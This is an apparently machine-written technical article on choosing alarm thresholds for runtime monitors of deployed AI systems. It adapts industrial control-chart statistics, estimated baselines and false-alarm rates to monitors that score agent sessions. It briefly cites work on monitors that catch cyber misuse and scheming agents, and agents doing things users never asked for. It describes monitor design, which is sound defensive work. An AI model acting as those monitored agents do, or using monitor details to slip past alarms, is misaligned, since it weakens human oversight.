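# Setting alarm thresholds for deployed AI monitors when the normal baseline is itself estimated

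## Runtime monitors, baseline samples and alarm thresholds

A runtime monitor is a program that scores the inputs, outputs, actions or internal activations of a deployed AI system and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold. AI companies use monitors to catch, for example, people who want a model's help with a cyberattack or AI agents doing something their users never asked for. A common way to choose the threshold is to score a sample of normal behaviour and set the threshold near the top of those scores. A different sample would have given a somewhat different threshold, and therefore a different rate of false alarms for as long as the monitor runs.

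Manufacturers faced this problem about a century ago. Their engineers monitor production lines with control charts, which compare new measurements with limits computed from earlier, normal production. Statisticians have since worked out in detail what goes wrong when those limits are based on too little data. Much, but not all, of that work applies to AI monitors.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

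Monitors come in several designs. A text classifier is a model trained to sort text into harmful and harmless. The one in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes in an AI model's answer together with the prompt that led to it. An activation probe is a much smaller model that computes a score from the AI system's hidden states, the internal numbers the system computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) and *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) both describe such probes, the second for cyber misuse. A language-model monitor is a general-purpose model given a written prompt. The one in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) receives the record of an agent's session, with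 the agent's private reasoning removed, and returns a suspicion score from 1 to 10. A drift detector compares recent traffic as a whole with reference traffic. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), for example, compares how often a model predicted each label over the last 50 items with that label's usual frequency.

Whatever the design, the output that matters here is a single number, the score, with higher meaning more suspicious. Write s for the score of a session and τ for the threshold. The rule is then

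alarm if s > τ, otherwise no alarm.

A false alarm is a benign session that scores above τ, and a missed detection is a harmful session that scores at or below it. The false alarm rate is the share of benign sessions that set off an alarm. It is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false, which can be much higher. Suppose 2 sessions in 2,000 are harmful and the monitor catches both. A false alarm rate of 1% still produces about 20 false alarms, so roughly nine alarms in ten are false.

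Raising τ reduces false alarms but misses more harmful inputs. This trade-off is worse when benign and harmful inputs have similar scores, as they do in cybersecurity because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, a request to attack a system looks a lot like a request to defend one. Kramár and colleagues choose τ by minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates on a validation set, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic. The other approach is to fix a tolerable false alarm rate first and accept the resulting detection rate. This approach needs only benign data to set the threshold, and it depends most on the sample of normal behaviour.

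How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what the alarm does. Cunningham and colleagues use a first-stage classifier that needs little compute and passes the exchanges it flags to a classifier that needs more, so it can flag about a tenth of all traffic. An alarm that blocks a paying customer or wakes an engineer has to go off much less often. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people who see repeated false warnings trust the monitor less and respond less to the next warning. The same paper found that true and false alarms often get similar scores, so a reviewer can't reliably filter out the false ones by starting with the highest scores.

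### The control chart and its two phases

Walter Shewhart drew up the first control chart in 1924 for an AT&T production facility, according to Chang and Ghafariasl (2025) in *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions*. The chart plots one measurement over time, with a centre line at the normal mean and a control limit on either side. It is meant to distinguish common causes, which always make a process vary a little, from assignable causes, which are unusual disruptions that someone could find and fix. When only common causes are at work, the process is in control and any alarm is false.

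The textbook chapter *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* retells an example in which an eleven-year-old boy recorded when his school bus arrived for about five weeks. The average was 18.9 minutes past eight, the estimated standard deviation was 2.8 minutes, and the upper limit, three standard deviations above the mean, was 27.4 minutes. Two arrivals exceeded the limit, at 27.5 and 28 minutes. The bus had a broken door opener on one of those mornings and a new driver on the other.

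Both of those mornings were also included in calculating the limit, which raised it. Practitioners therefore split the work into two phases. In Phase I they compute preliminary limits from past data, look for the cause of any point outside them, drop the points whose cause they can prevent in future, and compute the limits again. The remaining data are the baseline sample. In Phase II they compare each new measurement with the limits from Phase I. For an AI monitor, Phase I is the evaluation in which developers score benign sessions and compute τ, and Phase II is deployment.

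Chang and Ghafariasl give the standard guideline for Phase I as 100 to 125 observations. Jensen, Jones-Farmer and colleagues (2006) noted in *Effects of Parameter Estimation on Control Chart Properties* that many Phase II studies assume the true mean and standard deviation are known, even though statisticians were well aware that estimating them changes how a chart performs.

### Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA charts

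A Shewhart chart compares each observation with the limit on its own, without regard to what came before. In the notation of Gandy and Kvaløy (2011), in *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods*, the one-sided version signals at the first time t for which

f(Xₜ, ξ) > c.

Here Xₜ is the observation, ξ is the chart's parameters, and c is the threshold. The usual choice is the three-sigma limit, which sets f = (Xₜ − μ)/σ and c = 3, where μ and σ are the in-control mean and standard deviation. If the observations follow a normal distribution, an in-control point exceeds this limit with probability 0.00135.

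If the scores don't follow a normal distribution, the probability can be very different. NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, a page of the US standards institute's engineering handbook, gives the example of counts that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 0.8. Their chance of exceeding the upper three-sigma limit is 0.009, more than six times the figure for a normal distribution. Benign monitor scores that cluster near zero with a long right tail would cause the same problem. This is a decent reason to set τ by counting down from the highest baseline score, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution.

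Because it uses one point at a time, a Shewhart chart is slow to pick up a small, lasting change. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (Xₜ − μ)/σ − k), starting from S₀ = 0.

A CUSUM chart keeps a running sum to which each observation adds its standardised deviation from the mean, minus an allowance k. While the process is in control, the allowance pulls the sum back towards zero. After an upward shift larger than k, the sum tends to climb, and the chart signals an alarm when the sum passes a limit h. The usual k is half the shift one wants to detect, measured in standard deviations.

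*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from the same textbook, works through fifteen simulated observations with an in-control mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. After the seventh, the mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations. Every observation stays within the three-sigma limits of 35 and 65, so a Shewhart chart does not signal. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the CUSUM rises from 0.14 at the seventh observation to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, passing h and signaling at the twelfth.

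The EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) chart, due to S. W. Roberts in 1959, gets a similar effect by averaging:

Zₜ = λXₜ + (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁, usually starting from Z₀ = μ.

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.25 the newest observation counts for a quarter of the average, the one before it for three quarters of that, and so on back. The chart signals when Zₜ leaves the band

μ ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ)),

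where L sets the width. Setting λ = 1 gives back the Shewhart chart. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, ran the chart with λ = 0.25 and L = 3 on nineteen simulated observations whose mean rose by about one standard deviation after the tenth. It signalled at the sixteenth. A Shewhart chart with the same average time between false alarms had not signalled by the end. For a shift of that size, they calculated, the EWMA needs 10.9 observations on average and the Shewhart chart 54.6.

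Accumulating evidence across observations makes the CUSUM slower than the Shewhart chart to detect a large change. For a shift of three standard deviations, the textbook says the CUSUM takes 2.6 observations on average to raise an alarm, compared with 2.0 for the Shewhart chart. Engineers often run both at once.

### Item alarms and process alarms

AI monitors raise two kinds of alarm, and the factory results apply differently to each. An item alarm flags a session that looks harmful. For example, an agent that copies a password file should set one off. A process alarm signals that the stream as a whole has changed. Only a process alarm will detect a gradual rise in the average score in the week after a model update if no single session stands out. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes the difference as a move from "Is this answer good?" to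 "Has the system's behavior changed?" The same stream of scores can feed both kinds of alarm.

Control charts can be used for process alarms on AI monitors with little change. Xie defines the alarm time as the first t at which a statistic computed from the scores so far exceeds a limit b, and the Shewhart, CUSUM and EWMA charts all fit that form. *SHIFT-JEV* runs a CUSUM on the scores of a language-model decision system. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems*, apply Shewhart limits to groups of interacting AI agents and compute the limits from either a fixed initial period or a moving window of recent observations. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) reports a deployment of drift detection in a service with hundreds of millions of users.

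The assumptions behind textbook control charts carry over to AI monitors less well than the formulas do. The charts mostly assume that observations are independent, but Xie stresses that users adapt to earlier answers and tools feed their output back into later prompts. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) points out that classic methods often need the distribution of normal data to be known or to have a simple form, which is impractical for the free text that goes into and out of a language model. Reducing each session to one score eases this second problem, since a developer can at least estimate the distribution of a single number, but it does not remove the dependence between observations.

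Item alarms inherit only part of the theory. An item threshold works like a one-sided Shewhart limit, with the monitor's score in the place of f and τ in the place of c. There is no lower limit because nobody minds a very low score. "In control" now means that the session is benign. Given the threshold in use, each benign session then has the same probability of a false alarm,

p = P(s > τ),

and everything statisticians know about how errors in the baseline sample move p for a Shewhart chart applies directly.

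Their results on how quickly a chart catches a shift mostly don't apply here, because a harmful session is usually one event in a stream of other people's sessions, and the next one is probably benign. A CUSUM across sessions would mix one user's conduct with that of other users. Accumulating within a session does make sense, and some monitors do it. One of the baseline probes that Kramár and colleagues test runs an EWMA over the tokens of a single prompt, with λ = 0.5, and uses its highest value as the prompt's score, so there is still one number per prompt to compare with τ.

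Textbook control charts and item monitors also differ in what happens after an alarm. A textbook chart runs until its first signal, and then someone stops the process and looks for the cause. An item monitor flags a session and goes on to the next one with the same τ. Gandy and Kvaløy observe that in practice a control chart also usually keeps running on the same estimates after it signals, and that several charts sometimes share one set of estimates. They conclude that in such cases a chart's performance given its actual estimates matters more than its average performance over all the estimates it might have had. The argument is even stronger for an item threshold, which may apply to thousands of sessions a day. If an unlucky baseline sample put τ too low, the excess false alarms will recur every day until someone changes the threshold.

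### A monitor with 500 baseline sessions

The running example is a developer whose monitor scores each agent session on a scale fine enough that ties are negligible, which they would not be with whole-number scores from 1 to 10. Before launch, the developer runs 500 benign evaluation sessions through the monitor. The target false alarm rate is 1%, and 1% of 500 is 5, so the developer sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score. The monitor raises an alarm when a session scores strictly above the threshold. Four of the baseline sessions scored above it, one scored exactly at it, and 495 scored below it.

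Once deployed, the monitor scores 2,000 sessions a day, nearly all of them benign. At the target false alarm rate of 1%, it would raise 2,000 × 0.01 = 20 false alarms a day, so the developer hires enough reviewers to read about 20 sessions a day. If the true rate were 0.5%, they would see 10 a day, and at 2% they would see 40 and fall behind in the first week.

The threshold depends on only the few highest-scoring sessions, even though the baseline of 500 is well above the guideline of 100 to 125 observations. It is set at the fifth-highest score, so if three more of the 500 had happened to score above it, it would have been higher. The developer knows the false-alarm rate that the threshold was meant to have, but not its actual rate. The daily count of alarms isn't enough alone to establish that rate, because it mixes false alarms with true ones until someone has reviewed them.

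## False alarm rate, average run length and alarms over a period

A developer can state a false alarm target as a rate per session, as an average time until a false alarm, or as a limit on the chance of one over some period. If sessions are independent and the threshold stays fixed, any one of these determines the other two. Otherwise, a monitor can meet one target while badly missing another. We assume for now that the developer knows the distribution of benign scores exactly, so the true false alarm rate p equals the target rate.

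### From a rate to a run length

The run length R is the number of observations up to and including the first alarm. If each benign observation passes the threshold with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that the first t observations all stay below it is

P(R > t) = (1 − p)ᵗ.

The chance of at least one false alarm within T observations is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. This is the geometric distribution, and Gandy and Kvaløy give it as the run length distribution of any Shewhart chart with fixed parameters. The average run length, or ARL, is its mean. For a whole number that is at least 1, the mean equals the sum of P(R > t) over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, which gives

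ARL = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p.

The median run length is t = ln 2 / −ln(1 − p), where (1 − p)ᵗ falls to one half. When p is small, this is about 0.69/p.

A chart with three-sigma limits on both sides has p = 0.0027, twice the one-sided figure of 0.00135, which gives an ARL of 370 and a median run length of 257. With p = 1%, as in the running example, the ARL is 100, the median is 69, and the standard deviation is 99.5, almost as large as the mean. Most runs are shorter than average because a few very long ones pull the average up. In the running example, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, within the first 20 observations and 63% within the first 100.

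ARL is nonetheless the standard measure. Kenett and Pollak observe in *On assessing the performance of sequential procedures for detecting a change* that the literature on process control has focused mostly on it. But ARL can mislead someone who reads it as a typical waiting time. For example, *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) describes an alarm for patients who have had a heart attack. One threshold gave an ARL of about 180 measurements when a patient's potassium level was stable. The run length was roughly exponential (the continuous version of the geometric distribution), so the chance of a false alarm within 60 measurements was 1 − exp(−60/180), or 28%. Reducing that chance to 5% required a threshold with an ARL of about 1,203.

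### The case against ARL alone

In these examples, the chance of an early alarm can be calculated from the ARL only because the shape of the distribution is known. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, gives a deliberately silly procedure that tosses a coin and raises an alarm at the first observation on heads or the seventh on tails. Its ARL is (1 + 7)/2 = 4, but it has a 50% chance of an alarm at the first observation, compared with 25% for a chart with the same ARL and a constant alarm chance.

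Ramdas also builds a more realistic version for observations that follow a standard normal distribution. The threshold is 1.28 for the first observation, which gives a 10% chance of a false alarm, and 2.36 for each later one, which gives a 0.9% chance. The ARL is exactly 100, the same as for a chart with a constant 1% chance. If the mean has already risen by one standard deviation when monitoring starts, this chart detects the shift at the first observation 39% of the time, compared with 9% for the constant chart. It takes slightly longer to detect a shift that comes later, averaging 11.5 observations instead of 10.8.

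Some designers make this trade on purpose, for instance by starting a CUSUM's running sum above zero so it reacts faster just after a restart. It becomes a problem when someone compares charts only by ARL and detection speed, because a chart can look fast simply by raising many alarms early. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) therefore also requires that, for a target ARL of γ, the chance of a false alarm within the first m observations be at most m/γ. The constant 1% chart satisfies this. Its chance of a false alarm by the twentieth observation is 18%, against a limit of 20%. Ramdas's uneven chart fails at the first observation, where the chance is 10% and the limit is 1%.

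Yajun Mei raised another objection in 2008. As Kuhn, Mandjes and Taimre (2019), in *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection*, report, Mei gave examples of procedures that detect a change after a finite delay and yet have an infinite ARL. This can happen when the normal state is itself uncertain and the ARL averages over the possibilities. Suppose half of the possible normal states give an ARL of 50 and the other half give 10,000. The overall ARL is 5,025, which is no comfort to a developer whose system is in the first half. If the second group's ARL grows without limit, so does the average, and the first group still gets a false alarm every 50 observations. (A baseline estimated from a small sample creates much the same uncertainty.)

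Mei's article drew several replies in the journal *Sequential Analysis*. One of them, *Discussion on "Is Average Run Length to False Alarm Always an Informative Criterion?"* (2008), agreed with Mei and argued for limiting the chance of false detection locally in time, because detection is itself local in time.

The main defence of ARL is a theorem. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that for a broad class of charts the run length becomes nearly exponential as the threshold rises. The mean of an exponential distribution determines the chance of an alarm over any period, so the article calls ARL an "exhaustive performance metric". *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013) warns that it may not be exhaustive. They can both be right, because the exponential result requires independent or weakly dependent observations,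 according to Kuhn and colleagues, and does not cover a chart with a deliberately low first threshold or an uncertain normal state. For a fixed threshold, a known baseline and nearly independent observations, ARL does contain all the information, but the reader has to convert it to see the risk of an early alarm.

The alternatives to ARL put a limit on a probability. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) recounts a proposal by T. L. Lai from 1998, which limits the chance that the first false alarm falls within a window of m observations, wherever that window starts. A stricter version counts only the runs that have had no alarm before the window. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this version is hard to compute, and they study a simpler criterion:

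P(R ≤ N) ≤ α.

This condition means that the chance of a false alarm within the first N observations is at most α. Any chart that meets it has an ARL of at least N(1 − α), because each of the first N terms in the sum that gives the ARL is at least 1 − α. A chart can have an ARL this high without meeting the condition, as the coin toss shows.

The strictest target limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) notes that a procedure which meets this target must have an infinite ARL, since there is some chance that it never raises a false alarm. No fixed threshold with p above zero can meet the target, because even a 1% chance of a false alarm in each session means that one will eventually occur.

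### When sessions are not independent

Sessions on a real system are often related. One user may retry the same odd request twenty times, or a company may launch a thousand agents on copies of one task. Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Statistical process control via p-values*, worked out how much of the ARL guarantee still holds without any assumptions about such dependence.

Their charts plot p-values. For a monitor with a known baseline, the p-value of a session is the chance that a benign session scores at least as high, so a small p-value means a suspicious session. The chart signals when the p-value is at or below an alarm level a. The only requirement is that, in control, this happens with probability at most a at each observation. Then

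ARL ≥ 1/(2a) + 1/2.

With a = 1%, the guarantee is 50.5 observations, about half of the usual 100.

The proof uses the fact that, whatever the dependence between observations, the chance of an alarm somewhere in the first m is at most the sum of the m separate chances, which is at most ma. The chance that the run lasts at least m observations is therefore at least 1 − (m − 1)a. Adding these lower limits for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, until they reach zero, gives a lower limit on the mean run length. For a = 1%, the sum is 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 + … + 0.01 = 50.5.

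The worst case is possible, though the example is contrived. If exactly every hundredth session sets off an alarm and monitoring starts at a random point in the cycle, each session taken alone has a 1% chance of an alarm. The first alarm is equally likely to come at any session from the 1st to the 100th, so the ARL is 50.5.

The bound improves to the familiar 1/a if the chance of an alarm at each observation is at most a, whatever has happened so far. Nguyen and Wang call this conditional super-uniformity. A run that has lasted t − 1 observations then continues past the next one with probability at least 1 − a, so P(R > t) ≥ (1 − a)ᵗ. Summing over t = 0, 1, 2, … gives an average run length of at least 1/a. Independent sessions scored against a known baseline satisfy the condition. Charts with a Phase I sample can fail it, although Nguyen and Wang list them among the usual cases. An unlucky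 sample can leave every later session with an alarm chance above a, even if the average over all possible samples is exactly a.

In Nguyen and Wang's simulations, the actual mean was sometimes only 1.24 times the guaranteed minimum and sometimes nearly 24 times. Dependence can make the ARL much longer without reducing the number of alarms. Suppose false alarms come in bursts of ten, with a burst about once every 1,000 sessions. One session in a hundred still sets off a false alarm, but the ARL is close to 1,000, so anyone judging the monitor by its ARL would underestimate its false alarm rate by a factor of ten.

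For a monitor that keeps running after an alarm, the expected time to the k-th false alarm is more informative. Nguyen and Wang prove that it is at least k/(2a) + 1/2 with no assumption about dependence, and at least k/a under the stronger condition. In the running example, twenty alarms fill the reviewers' day. The expected time to the twentieth false alarm is at least 2,000 sessions, or one day, under the stronger condition, and at least about 1,000 sessions without it.

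### Alarms a day, and how many of them are true

The expected number of false alarms is easier to work with than the run length because it equals the number of benign sessions times p, whether or not the sessions are independent. In the running example, with 20 false alarms expected per day, the first comes after about 72 minutes on average if traffic is even around the clock.

Dependence between sessions affects how much the daily number of false alarms varies. If sessions are independent, that number has a standard deviation of √(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 4.4, and will be between 11 and 29 on roughly 19 days in 20. Reviewers with time for exactly 20 alarms a day would therefore fall behind on many days even if the threshold were perfect, and they would fall further behind on the bad days if alarms came in bursts.

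How much of the reviewers' work is useful depends on how rare harm is. Let π be the share of sessions that are harmful and d the share of those that the monitor catches. The share of alarms that are true is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)p).

Suppose that one session in 10,000 is harmful and that the monitor catches 80% of harmful sessions. In 100 days it scores 200,000 sessions, of which 20 are harmful. It catches 16, misses 4 and raises about 2,000 false alarms, so about 0.8% of its alarms (16 of 2,016) are true. Reviewers read about 126 alarms for each harmful session they find. The table gives the same calculation for lower false alarm rates.

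| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | ARL in sessions | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 100 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 10,000 | 44% |

The lower rows overstate performance because they assume detection stays at 80%, when a higher threshold would miss more harmful sessions. Even with that assumption, a monitor that flags only one benign session in 10,000 produces more false alarms than true ones here.

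A sample of benign sessions can support a target for the false alarm rate but not for the share of true alarms, because it provides information about p and none about π. Reviewers notice the share of true alarms, but it depends on π, which a developer rarely knows and attackers can change. If harmful sessions became ten times as common, the share in the top row would rise from 0.8% to about 7% with no change in the monitor.

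### Targets for item alarms and process alarms

For item alarms, a sensible target is a false alarm rate per session, calculated by dividing the number of false alarms reviewers can handle in a day by the number of sessions that day. ARL adds little, because the monitor does not stop at its first alarm. Limiting the chance of any false alarm in a day would be far too strict. At p = 1%, the chance of a day without false alarms is about two in a billion. To have no false alarms on 95% of days, the developer would need p = 0.0026%, which is 390 times lower, and the monitor would miss many more harmful sessions.

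The one exception is an item alarm that blocks the user, because customers care about their chance of being blocked over a month of ordinary use. If sessions are independent, a benign customer with 50 sessions a month and a 1% chance of a false alarm in each has about a 40% chance of at least one. It therefore makes sense to limit each customer's false alarms over a period, alongside the daily rate.

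Each process alarm starts an investigation, and a developer can tolerate only a few false ones a year. A better target for these alarms is the chance of a false alarm over a period the developer plans for, such as the time until the next model release. If a developer plots one summary of each day's scores on a Shewhart chart with a one-sided three-sigma limit, and the summaries are independent and normally distributed, the ARL is 741 days, or about two years, but the chance of a false alarm within the first year is still 39%.

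To limit that chance to β over T observations, Gandy and Kvaløy turn the earlier formula around:

p = 1 − (1 − β)^(1/T).

For a 10% chance of any false alarm over 365 days, the daily false alarm probability p must be 0.00029, which gives an ARL of nine and a half years. The ARL must be this long even if the developer may replace the monitor within months. This raises the limit from 3 to about 3.44 standard deviations, and the average time to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation from 44 days to about 137. That delay is a strong reason to use a CUSUM or EWMA chart for process alarms, with its limit set to give the same 10% chance over the year.

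## How an estimated baseline changes a chart's false alarms

The calculations so far have taken the false alarm rate p as known, but in practice it depends on the baseline sample. If 100 developers ran identical systems and each applied the same rule to 500 benign sessions of their own, they would get 100 different thresholds and 100 different false alarm rates, even if none of them made a mistake.

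Statisticians call this practitioner-to-practitioner variability. *How Generative AI models such as ChatGPT can be (Mis)Used in SPC* (2023) explains that the term refers to the variation that remains when everyone applies the same procedure to the same process. It does not cover differences in chart type, software or the handling of outliers. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*, observe that manufacturers often treat uncertain measurement information as fixed when making later decisions. A developer does much the same by quoting "a 1% false alarm rate" for a threshold estimated from a sample.

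### Conditional and average performance

Write B for the baseline sample and τ(B) for the threshold computed from it. The conditional false alarm rate is the chance that a new benign session scores above that particular threshold:

p(B) = P(s > τ(B), given B).

Once the developer has drawn the sample, τ(B) is fixed. For independent sessions, the run length is then geometric, as before, and the conditional ARL is 1/p(B). Before the draw, B is random, so p(B) and 1/p(B) are too. Averaging them over every baseline sample the developer might have drawn gives the average false alarm rate, E[p(B)], and the average (or unconditional) ARL, E[1/p(B)].

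For decades, most research reported the averages. In 2016, Jardim, Chakraborti and Epprecht argued in *Effects of Standard Deviation Estimation on The X̄ Control Chart* for using the conditional values instead, because a user most likely has only one baseline sample and the chart's performance depends on the estimates from it. A developer whose threshold produces false alarms at a rate of 3% isn't helped by another developer's rate of 0.3%.

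*CUSUM ARL* (2019) defends using the average ARL for the self-starting CUSUM, a chart whose operator collects a fresh warm-up sample before every run and discards it after the alarm. The operator sees one run from each baseline, so over many runs the mean run length converges to the average ARL. The paper adds that conditioning on part of the data would cast doubt on many valid statistical procedures.

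The argument is right for that chart, but not for an item monitor, which keeps the same τ after each alarm. The average matters to a company that runs a hundred monitors, each with its own baseline, and has one team review all their alarms. The team's total workload depends on the average rate, even if a few monitors produce most of it.

### The normal case, step by step

If benign scores follow a normal distribution, the conditional false alarm rate has an exact formula. The developer estimates the true mean μ and standard deviation σ from n baseline scores as μ̂ and σ̂, and sets the threshold at μ̂ + cσ̂. If the estimates were perfect, c = 2.326 would give a false alarm rate of 1%.

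A new benign score X sets off an alarm with probability

p = P(X > μ̂ + cσ̂) = 1 − Φ((μ̂ + cσ̂ − μ)/σ),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is at most x. Splitting the fraction in two gives

p = 1 − Φ(c·σ̂/σ + (μ̂ − μ)/σ).

The error in the mean, (μ̂ − μ)/σ, follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n, so we can write it as Z/√n with Z standard normal. The ratio σ̂/σ has the same distribution as √(W/(n − 1)), where W is a chi-square variable with n − 1 degrees of freedom (the sum of n − 1 squared independent standard normals). For normal data the two errors are independent. The result, which Gandy and Kvaløy state, is

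p = 1 − Φ(c√(W/(n − 1)) + Z/√n).

The unknown μ and σ have dropped out, so the spread of possible false alarm rates depends only on c and n.

With n = 50, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 10% and the estimated mean by about 0.14σ. If both are too low by that much, the threshold is 2.326 × 0.9 − 0.14 = 1.95 true standard deviations above the true mean, and the false alarm rate is about 2.5% instead of 1%. With n = 500, the typical errors are about 3% and 0.045σ, and if both estimates are too low by those amounts, the false alarm rate is about 1.4%.

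The table shows the range for a target false-alarm rate of 1%. The last two columns cover the middle 90% of baseline samples, so one developer in 20 has a rate above the upper figure. The daily numbers are expected false alarms among 2,000 benign sessions.

| Baseline scores | Average false alarm rate | Conditional rate, middle 90% | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.28% | 0.28% to 3.1% | 6 to 62 |
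| 500 | 1.03% | 0.68% to 1.45% | 14 to 29 |
| 5,000 | 1.00% | 0.89% to 1.13% | 18 to 23 |

With 500 scores, the average false alarm rate is almost exactly on target, but estimation error still makes the rate vary from one developer to another. One in 20 developers would face at least 29 false alarms a day but have enough reviewers for only 20.

Most of the error comes from estimating the standard deviation. The number inside Φ has a variance of roughly c²/(2n) + 1/n, where the first term comes from σ̂ and the second from μ̂. The first term is 2.7 times the second for c = 2.326, and 4.5 times for a three-sigma limit. *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020) reports the same pattern from comparisons of Shewhart charts, where errors in the mean affected performance much less than errors in the standard deviation.

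The formula also implies that errors shrink with the square root of n, so halving them takes four times as much data. For the same baseline, the relative error is larger when the target false alarm rate is lower. With 500 scores, a 1% false alarm rate is typically off by about 23% of its value, while the 0.135% rate of a three-sigma limit is typically off by about 34%.

All this assumes that the scores are normally distributed, which lets every score contribute to the estimate. The running example instead sets the threshold at the fifth-highest of 500 scores. This method doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it is less precise, as the next section shows.

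### Why the average run length can rise

Estimating the limits usually makes false alarms more common, but it can also lengthen the average time to the first false alarm.

*On the Sample Size Problem for X̄ and X Shewhart Control Charts* (Quesenberry, 1992) examines charts that plot the mean of five measurements at a time, with three-sigma limits on both sides. Estimating the limits from 30 baseline samples of five, a commonly recommended amount, raised the false alarm probability from 0.0027 to 0.00378, averaged over baselines. The average run length (ARL) also rose, from 370 with known limits to 403 in the simulation, although one over the new false alarm probability is only 265.

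Suppose half of all baseline samples produce a monitor with a 0.5% false alarm rate, and the other half produce one with a 2% rate. The average rate is 1.25%, worse than the 1% target. But the two conditional ARLs are 200 and 50, so the average ARL is 125, better than the target of 100. This happens because the first monitor's ARL is 100 observations above the target, while the second's is only 50 below it.

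Because 1/p is convex, its average is at least one over the average of p. It rises steeply as p approaches zero, so a few baselines that set the limits far too wide can dominate the mean. Knoth (2021), in *Controlling the EWMA S² control chart false alarm behavior*, describes an EWMA chart of variances with a target ARL of 500. With only ten baseline samples of five observations each, the chart had about a one in ten chance of going 100,000 observations without a false alarm.

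The average ARL can fall below its target despite convexity, because the average of p also rises and either effect can be larger. *Estimated Phase II Weibull control chart for monitoring times between events* (2025) covers charts for the waiting time between events such as failures. When the baseline was small, the average conditional ARL was below its target of 370. At least half of the simulated charts had a conditional ARL below the target.

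Early false alarms become more common even where the average ARL rises. In the two-baseline example, the chance of at least one false alarm in the first 20 sessions is 9.5% for one monitor and 33.2% for the other. The average is 21.4%, compared with 18.2% for a monitor whose false-alarm rate is exactly 1%. Someone who judged the estimated threshold only by its average ARL would miss this increase and consider the threshold an improvement.

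The run length is also no longer geometric, because the same estimated threshold applies to every session. A false alarm is evidence that the threshold is too low, so it raises our estimate of the chance of further false alarms. In the example, if we don't know which monitor we have, the chance of a false alarm in any one session is 1.25%. Right after a false alarm it is 1.7%, and after 100 sessions with no alarm it is about 0.77%, since the monitor is then probably the one with the lower rate. Each monitor's own rate stays the same throughout, and its false alarms are independent given its threshold, so the dependence appears only when we average over baselines.

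Quesenberry measured this with the standard deviation of the run length, which is just under the mean for a geometric distribution. In the chart with 30 baseline samples, the standard deviation was 563 and the mean was 403. Many very short runs and a few very long ones push the standard deviation above the mean in this way.

The paradox has led to some bad corrections. Since estimation can inflate the average ARL, a designer who adjusts the limits until the average equals its target will tighten them, which produces still more early false alarms. Gandy and Kvaløy found that this correction was small for the CUSUM but went in the wrong direction. Knoth gives an example from published results for an EWMA chart of log variances, which the designers had adjusted to an average in-control ARL of 370.4. The chart took 22.6 observations on average to detect a 20% rise in the standard deviation when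 the normal variance was known, 20.5 when it was estimated from 80 baseline samples, and 13.1 when it was estimated from ten. Detection is faster with fewer baseline samples only because the limits are tighter, which also causes many more early false alarms.

### How much baseline data is enough

The old advice was to take 20 to 30 baseline samples of five measurements each, or 100 to 150 measurements in all. According to Quesenberry, this advice apparently rested on experience rather than calculation.

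Quesenberry instead proposed treating a baseline as large enough when the mean and standard deviation of the run length for a chart with estimated limits are both close to their values with known limits, which are about 370. The simulations of single-measurement charts gave these means and standard deviations for three of the baseline sizes:

| Baseline measurements | Mean run length | Standard deviation |
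|---|---|---|
| 100 | 574 | 1,218 |
| 300 | 428 | 561 |
| 2,000 | 379 | 398 |

A baseline needed about 2,000 measurements to pass that test. Quesenberry nonetheless recommended at least 300, apparently as a compromise with what a factory could collect. For charts of sample means, the version published in 1993 recommended at least 400/(r − 1) baseline samples of r measurements each, a rule that later authors quoted. Each sample contributes r − 1 degrees of freedom to the estimate of the standard deviation, so the rule requires at least 400 degrees of freedom in total. For samples of five, that means at least 100 samples, or 500 measurements.

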